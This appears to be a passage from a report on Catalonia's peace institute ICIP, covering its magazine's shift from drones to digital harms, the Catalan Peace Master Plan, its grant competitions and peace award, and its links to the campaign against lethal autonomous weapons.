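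The other contributions deal more directly with actual conflicts. Ahmad Qadi describes how Israel has used AI-generated content and bot farms to turn Western opinion against Palestinians. Sanjana Hattotuwa looks at how manipulated opinion online affects closed peace negotiations, and wants mediators to have a say in how digital platforms are designed. Stephanie Williams, who took part in the UN's efforts in Libya in 2019 and 2020, recalls online hatred that endangered women negotiators, including her. But she also describes online dialogues in which AI summaries of what Libyans wanted helped put pressure on their politicians.

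Wahbi Abdelrahman writes about a digital archive that protects Sudan's culture from the war, and Nerima Wako writes about online activists in East Africa and the governments that repress them. Luke Thorburn explains how to design a ranking algorithm that favours statements that opponents agree on, an approach the Alliance for Middle East Peace has used.

It contains little about weapons. Tauchnitz mentions autonomous weapons once, as an obvious threat that her analysis needs to go beyond. Her analysis and the introduction both cover Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, but neither covers the software that Israel has reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

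### From missiles to social media

The two issues are nearly twelve years apart and have little in common beyond an interest in technology:

| | Issue 19, February 2014 | Issue 43, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Armed drones and autonomous weapons | Social media, AI and digital surveillance |
| Main harms | Civilian deaths and unlawful killing | Polarisation, lost trust, repression |
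| Those held responsible | States, above all the United States | Technology companies and states |
| Main remedies | Treaty rules, a moratorium, a ban on killer robots | Better design, regulation, online dialogue |

Build Up's interests and the arrival of chatbots and other AI in daily life partly explain the change. Issue 43 also covers harms that people in Catalonia might experience themselves, while the drone strikes of 2014 were far away.

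Still, it is odd that ICIP's magazine gave weapons much less attention just as the subject became more urgent. Few states used armed drones in 2014. By late 2025, drones were central to the war in Ukraine, and some had software that could keep following a target after the operator lost contact.

### Security without the army

ICIP covers military questions in a work area called alternatives for security. *Security Alternatives*, updated in April 2026, criticises the usual security model for serving the state and paying too little attention to what people need. Security centred on citizens would mean equal rights, an end to discrimination, and work on the causes of violence as well as its visible forms. ICIP draws on feminism and pacifism, and starts from the hypothesis that a security model not based on peacebuilding will fail.

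Much of the practical work concerns the police. Since 2021 ICIP has coordinated a working group on public security in Catalonia, which runs workshops for police forces on handling conflict. It also sent recommendations to a parliamentary commission on the police model, according to ICIP's *Alternatives of security*. ICIP has worked since 2020 with organisations from Colombia and Mexico on a project about women, peace and security that includes a feminist school and plans for a Latin American network. Its publications include reports on feminist security and on security at Catalan universities, and a 2023 survey on coexistence and security.

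The boldest text on armies is ICIP's *Construir un estat segur i en pau* (2016), a book published during the independence movement and written by members of a seminar on how to build a peaceful state. Its contents, as listed by ICIP (2021), include chapters on doing without armies, non-military defence and security at the moment of independence, and a constitutional proposal for a "republic of peace".

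ICIP and CIDOB held five webinars on militarisation and deterrence between 7 May and 3 June 2026. The programme, ICIP's *Rethinking Security in Europe* (2026), describes a security order that is "crumbling" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the change in American policy. At the first session, ICIP hosted Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics and Tutku Ayhan of IBEI, a research institute in Barcelona.

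European defence spending now exceeds half a trillion euros a year, according to the Council of Europe's *Alain Berset*. In response, ICIP's *Reorient Public Security Policies* warns against rearmament and argues for "common security". The idea goes back to a commission that Swedish politician Olof Palme led during the Cold War. No country can make itself safe alone, because its safety also depends on how its rivals react. If one side arms out of fear, the other becomes afraid and arms too, and both may end up less safe and poorer.

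The obvious objection is that some governments attack because they think they can win. *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026), a paper from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, argues that Europe needs credible deterrence and doesn't yet have it. Europe spends about half as much on defence as the United States, gets less fighting power for its money because its forces are fragmented, and still relies on the Americans for intelligence and command systems. Supporters of deterrence can also point out that Russia has invaded Ukraine but not the Baltic states, which, unlike Ukraine, belong to NATO.

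Common security is only a partial answer. ICIP writes that dialogue can restore security "in the medium and long term", which leaves open what a country should do when an invasion is imminent. Dialogue also requires a willing partner. But nobody can prove that deterrence has prevented a particular war, and an arms race makes accidental war more likely. Dialogue and deterrence can also coexist to some extent. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, one of the better examples of security through dialogue, were an agreement between heavily armed blocs. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, takes a similar middle position when he says that Europe can't rely on rearmament alone.

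### The Peace Master Plan

Catalonia's Peace Master Plan may give ICIP's ideas about security more practical effect. It will set the Catalan Government's peace policy, including priorities and funding, for four years. The Government, the Catalan Council for the Fostering of Peace, ICIP and peace organisations prepared for it through a public consultation, the Catalan Forum for Peace. ICIP counted 505 participants and 913 proposals: 301 from deliberative sessions, 467 from sessions run by organisations and 145 submitted online. The organisations included FundiPau, Centre Delàs, trade unions and the Department of the Interior. Because so many committed groups took part, the proposals reflect what the peace movement wants more than what most Catalans think.

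One of the preparatory papers, Fòrum Català per la Pau's background sheet *Eix 3. Conflictes, violència i pau*, describes research into weapons that can kill autonomously as the most important leap among new types of arms, and a threat to international humanitarian law. This is its only mention of killer robots. Its questions for participants include how the plan could guide work for disarmament, demilitarisation and the removal of nuclear weapons, but none is about autonomous weapons or military AI.

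The proposals on money are more concrete. Josep Maria Royo, a peace researcher and member of Lafede, the federation of Catalan organisations for global justice, described two of them in Xarxanet's *The Catalan Forum for Peace outlines Catalonia’s first public peace policy*. One would stop public funds from going to the arms industry, and the other would have public bodies avoid banks that finance it. ICIP's task was to turn the proposals into a first document for the Government to revise. The Council then gives its opinion and Parliament votes.

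On 22 September 2026, Lafede published its own list of ten priorities for the plan, *10 prioritats de Lafede per a la política pública de pau* (Lafede.cat, 2026). It reported that the Council had approved a base document and that the Government would present its proposal in the autumn, and it hoped to see the final text by the end of the year. According to Sànchez Clivillé's *Vox and Aliança threaten the anti-militarist consensus that existed in Catalonia* (2026), Lafede had already accused the governing Socialists of promoting meetings with large arms companies to help them get public funding. Its co-president, Arés Perceval, warned that two far-right parties, Vox and Aliança Catalana, had "totally threatened" the old agreement on peace. In September Lafede was more hopeful and credited the plan partly to a consensus among the parliamentary groups.

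The Spanish state controls defence, so the plan can't ban killer robots or decide what the army buys. But the Catalan Government awards research grants, helps companies and chooses which banks it uses. If the final plan keeps the proposals on public money, they could affect firms and laboratories that work on autonomous weapons. Much of the software and many of the sensors in such weapons also have civilian uses, so a rule against funding "the arms industry" could easily miss them.

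## Grants, events, prizes and ties to the campaign against killer robots

ICIP has a small amount of public money to give away. It runs two grant competitions a year, one for non-profit organisations and one for researchers, with €80,000 in each. It also sponsors events and gives an annual peace award. Some of this support has gone to people who campaign against killer robots, but only one of its known grants was for work about these weapons.

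### How the grants work

The competitions have similar rules, which ICIP's *Subvencions per a projectes d'entitats sense afany de lucre* (2026) explains for organisations and a presentation by ICIP (2026) explains for researchers:

| | Organisations | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Associations, foundations and non-profit cooperatives based in Catalonia | Universities and research centres in Catalonia |
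| Grant per project | €3,000 to €12,000 | €6,000 to €10,000 |
| Minimum score out of 100 | 60 | 50 for first-time applicants, 60 for others |
| Applications, 2020 to 2025 | 208 | 110 |
| Grants, 2020 to 2025 | 43 | 44 |

Over those six years, about one in five applications from organisations succeeded, compared with two in five from researchers. In 2025, ICIP funded only 7 of the 54 projects that organisations proposed.

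A committee of three to seven ICIP staff or board members scores each application. For organisations, the quality of the proposal counts for up to 25 points, its fit with ICIP's themes for up to 20 and its social impact for up to 15. Another 15 depend on how well the project reflects ICIP's principles, such as nonviolence, human security and attention to gender. The remaining points are for feasibility, the budget and work with partners. A project that scores below 15 on thematic fit is rejected regardless of its other scores.

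Groups from outside the Barcelona metropolitan area get five extra points, and groups that haven't applied in the last five rounds get four. ICIP then funds projects from the highest score down until the money runs out. It pays 70% of each grant at the start and the rest once the group has accounted for its spending. Projects can last up to a year.

In the research competition, thematic fit is worth 20 points and scientific quality 15, so the choice of subject matters a great deal. The themes for 2026 were ICIP's four work areas, the history of Catalan pacifism, and the thousandth anniversary of the Peace and Truce assemblies, medieval gatherings that tried to limit feudal violence. A researcher studying killer robots would have to present the work as "security alternatives", a theme that includes the militarisation of conflicts. The subject fits more easily in the competition for organisations,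 where one theme explicitly includes disarmament.

### The 2026 grants

On 7 September 2026, ICIP (2026) announced that seven organisations would share the full €80,000. Each must have received at least €8,000, since six grants at the €12,000 maximum would total €72,000. FundiPau won a grant for a project on demilitarisation and nonviolent resistance in wartime, and Blauhaus Audiovisual won one for *Els algoritmes de la guerra* ("The algorithms of war"). The latter's title suggests a project on military AI, which would make it the year's most closely related grant to killer robots. The other five projects include work with Afghan women and with the Kurdish diaspora in Catalonia. Centre Delàs, an independent research centre in Barcelona that studies disarmament and militarism, was not among the winners.

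Eight research projects shared €78,420, with seven receiving the maximum of €10,000 each. Only one, a study of nuclear technology and security by the Open University of Catalonia, is clearly about weapons. The others cover subjects such as online hatred among young people, slavery in school textbooks and women's leadership in Casamance, a region of Senegal.

ICIP's *Resolució definitiva en el marc de la convocatòria per a la concessió* (2026) also lists the fifteen research proposals it turned down. One was about using AI to support dialogue and multilateralism. Judging by their titles, none was about autonomous weapons. The small number of ICIP grants on the subject may therefore reflect what Catalan researchers choose to propose more than ICIP's preferences.

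Neither Centre Delàs nor FundiPau won a grant in 2025. The funded project closest to the subject of killer robots was Novact's study of how Israel's methods of repression spread around the Mediterranean. Novact is a Barcelona organisation that promotes nonviolence.

### The grant on autonomous weapons

The exception is project 2016RICIP00007, on the difficulties of agreeing international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. It covered the use of these weapons, human control over them in operation and their supply by private companies. It was probably funded through the 2016 research competition, judging by its number. Its best-documented result is a free workshop at the University of Barcelona's law faculty on the morning of 18 June 2018. ICIP sponsored the workshop, and a committee of three professors and a doctoral student, Milton Meza-Rivas, organised it.

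The programme, the University of Barcelona's *Regulating autonomous weapons systems* (2018), had three main speakers:

- Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, spoke about the technology. He also chaired an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association.
- Maya Brehm, by then an adviser to Article 36, represented Stop Killer Robots. Her subject was how private companies could help to create or maintain meaningful human control.
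- Robert Frau, a researcher at Viadrina University in Germany, covered the implications of "dehumanised" warfare for humanitarian law and human rights law.

ICIP had already supported Brehm's work four years earlier, when its magazine published her article on killer robots, one of two it ran on the subject. Her subject in Barcelona was newer. Much of the debate in Geneva is about what states and commanders must do, but companies write the software. If a company designs a system that gives its operator three seconds to react, a commander can't add meaningful control later by issuing an order.

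Meza-Rivas, who represented the university at the CCW's group of governmental experts, then chaired a fifty-minute round table on the CCW talks. The panellists were Jordi Calvo, the coordinator of Centre Delàs; Lieutenant Colonel Félix Manjón Martín, who worked on defence policy at the Spanish defence ministry; and Pablo Jiménez Schlegl, who headed the robotics department at a public research institute in Barcelona.

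This panel is probably the best argument for ICIP's sponsorship. A disarmament group would find it harder to get a serving officer to an event, and the ministry had little reason to organise a debate with its critics. But the main talks were less balanced. One of the three speakers represented the campaign, and nobody on the programme was assigned to defend autonomous weapons.

### The thesis that followed

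Meza-Rivas finished his doctorate the next year. In *El desarrollo y el uso de los sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, he examined the law on using lethal autonomous weapons in wars between states. He proposed defining them by what they do and how much control people have over them. He then assessed them against the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, and the ban on refusing to take prisoners. In the last chapter, he considered whether the individuals involved, their commanders or the state would be responsible for a war crime.

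ICIP's grant may have helped him indirectly, since he worked with the same people on the same subject, but the thesis should be credited to him and the university. Two of the workshop's organisers, Jordi Bonet and Antonio Madrid, supervised it, and a third, the computer scientist Maite López-Sánchez, helped him with the technical side. His acknowledgements don't mention ICIP, but he thanks the law faculty for choosing him as its representative in the Geneva discussions and for helping to pay for a research stay at the University of Geneva. The thesis also has no chapter on private companies, which were a distinctive part of the ICIP project.

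### The Peace in Progress Award

ICIP has given its Peace in Progress Award since 2011. People and organisations anywhere in the world are eligible, and ICIP's board chooses the winner. The award received 25 valid nominations in 2025, the most so far. The winner receives a sculpture by Adolfo Pérez Esquivel, the Argentine artist and Nobel peace laureate, and a sum of money, which was €6,000 in 2025, according to ICIP (2026), and €10,000 for 2026. The deadline for 2026 nominations was in April, according to fundsforNGOs. The ceremony takes place in the Catalan Parliament each September, in the week of the International Day of Peace.

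Two of the winners have a strong connection with disarmament. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which won in 2014, dates from the First World War and has lobbied for disarmament ever since. Its German and Kenyan sections belong to Stop Killer Robots. Arcadi Oliveres, who won in 2017, was a Catalan economist who campaigned for decades against the arms trade and military spending. He had been a member of ICIP's board until November 2013, as ICIP reported at the time. The institute was therefore giving a prize to someone who had helped to run it, although he had left four years earlier and few people in Catalonia would have questioned his record.

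Pepe Beúnza, the first winner, opposed armies more than any particular weapon. He was the first person in Spain to refuse military service on political grounds, and went to prison for it under Franco. Later awards have mostly gone to victims of violence and to local peacebuilders. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, lists the families of Algeria's disappeared as the 2019 winners and two organisations of Bosnian war victims as the 2023 winners. The 2025 winner was Women Now for Development, which supports Syrian women.

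In 2026 the board gave the award to the Platform of Women for Peace in Casamance, which brings together 15 women's organisations. Separatists there have been in conflict with the Senegalese state since 1982, and the platform has worked for a settlement since 2010. ICIP praised it for breaking the silence about the war and for creating local and national spaces where communities can talk. The award was also meant to draw attention to a conflict little known outside West Africa.

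The award has therefore done little for the campaign against killer robots. Among these winners, only WILPF has a clear link to the campaign, and WILPF's work on disarmament is much older and broader.

### Whether ICIP belongs to the campaign

ICIP doesn't appear to be a member of Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's list of Spanish members includes Centre Delàs, the peace centres CEIPAZ and Gernika Gogoratuz, the university institute DEMOSPAZ, a Basque engineering group and the Spanish Association for Peace Research (AIPAZ), but not ICIP. ICIP also doesn't mention the campaign in its account of the networks it took part in during 2025, which are mostly about Latin America, peace research and European peacebuilding policy.

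ICIP is indirectly linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign through AIPAZ, a network of 25 organisations, research centres and individuals. ICIP has belonged to AIPAZ since 2008, and AIPAZ belongs to the campaign. This probably commits ICIP to very little, because a network can join a campaign without binding its members, and a group that wants to campaign can join by itself, as Centre Delàs did.

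As a public institute, ICIP would also be an odd member of Stop Killer Robots, which describes itself as a coalition of non-governmental organisations and academic partners and wants to put pressure on governments. The Catalan Government names three of ICIP's board members and provides nearly all of its money. ICIP could perhaps join as an academic partner, but paying for a workshop fits better with its duty to advise public administrations.

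The campaign has moved closer to ICIP's recent interests. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, Stop Killer Robots decided to look beyond autonomous weapons to AI that helps soldiers choose targets, and to what it calls the "pipeline of harm". This begins when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with an algorithm using it to choose people to attack. Surveillance and the misuse of data were also major themes of ICIP's 2025 magazine issue.

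### What Centre Delàs and FundiPau did

Organisations other than ICIP have done the campaigning in Spain. On 11 March 2019, five of them presented Stop Killer Robots at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid. According to ICRAC's *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots*, they were Centre Delàs, FundiPau, CEIPAZ, DEMOSPAZ and ICRAC itself, the scientists' committee that Noel Sharkey chaired. Two academics from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, Roser Martínez Quirante and Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, opened the evening with their book on AI and lethal autonomous weapons. ICRAC linked the event to the electoral cycle, and Spain held a general election seven weeks later.

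FundiPau took part in the launch, which shows that it supported the campaign, but its formal status is unclear because it isn't among the listed Spanish members either. There is more evidence of steady work by Centre Delàs. In Xarxanet's *Tica Font*, one of its founders explained that the centre takes part in international debates and tries to get the Spanish public to form an opinion. The centre gives talks at universities, mainly to law and computer engineering students, meets members of the Spanish parliament's defence committee, and keeps in touch with the ambassador who handles the subject.

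Font thought that ten years of international talks had produced only an agreement to reflect, and that the public wasn't yet worried. She argued that governments follow opinion polls, so they won't act until people are scandalised. She placed her hope in middle-sized countries that buy weapons but don't develop them. These countries had helped to pass the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers did not join.

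By 2025 the campaign had better access to politicians and officials. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez met Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, to argue for firm rules on military AI. Campaigners also produced a report with Centre Delàs on the legal and ethical case for a ban, and gave it to members of parliament and officials. In September that year, Spain was one of 42 states that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots reports both the lobbying and the declaration but doesn't claim that the lobbying led Spain to sign. France, Germany and Italy also signed, so Spain may have followed its European partners.

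### Ties between the people

The peace movement in Catalonia is small, and the same people belong to several of its organisations. Before Masllorens, another leader of FundiPau, Alfons Banda, joined ICIP's board. He was FundiPau's president when ICIP's *Board of Governors* listed him among the institute's first twelve board members. ICIP now gives an Alfons Banda Award for research by secondary school students. In 2025 it went to the project "Between bombs and memories" and to one about rape culture.

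Font connects ICIP with Centre Delàs. She directed ICIP for part of the 2010s, and its *Agenda* (2011) shows her already speaking for it at a session on the World Social Forum in March 2011. Jordi Calvo, later the Centre Delàs panellist at the Barcelona workshop, introduced the session.

The organisations still work together. In March 2025, ICIP, FundiPau and Novact held a session with the Israeli historian Meir Margalit. That November, ICIP and Centre Delàs ran an online seminar on technology, war and patriarchy. An ICIP staff member chaired it, and Dúnia Camps-Febrer and Pere Brunet, who had written a paper on "feminist technologies" for Centre Delàs, spoke about how to design technology around care and cooperation instead of domination.

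### Whether ICIP favours its friends

This raises a worry about conflicts of interest. ICIP staff and board members score the applications, and the president makes the final decision on research grants and presumably on the others too. In 2026 the president was a former head of FundiPau, and FundiPau won a grant in the more competitive of the two competitions. ICIP says that this line of grants helps it to support "emerging" organisations, but FundiPau dates from the 1980s.

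ICIP can answer that the law requires it to support the peace movement and its campaigns. It could hardly do this without funding people it knows, because the most experienced organisations have also supplied many of its board members. A rule excluding every group with a tie to the board would shut out much of the movement. Spanish law is narrower and requires officials to step aside for reasons such as close friendship, a personal interest or recent professional work for an applicant. Masllorens joined ICIP's board in 2016, so a presidency before then would probably not disqualify him ten years later.

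ICIP could meet its duty to support the movement just as well by funding a peace group other than FundiPau, and FundiPau's rivals are entitled to a fair contest. The published criteria help, as do the extra points for groups that haven't applied recently. The official who proposes the research grants must give reasons for departing from the committee's assessment, and losing applicants can go to court. But the final decision on the 2026 research grants gives no scores, even for the winners. Publishing the scores for both competitions, along with the names of anyone who stepped aside, would take very little effort and let outsiders check whether the contests were fair.

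ICIP's grant results don't look like favouritism. FundiPau won one of the 30 grants ICIP made in 2025 and 2026, and Centre Delàs, which has equally close ties to the institute, won none. However, the centre didn't apply for a research grant in 2026 and may not have applied for the others, which weakens this evidence. It has found money elsewhere for its work on killer robots. In *La necessitat i la possibilitat de prohibir les armes explosives*, Farrés, Brunet and colleagues credit the town council of Sant Cugat del Vallès with funding the centre's project against explosive, nuclear and lethal autonomous weapons.
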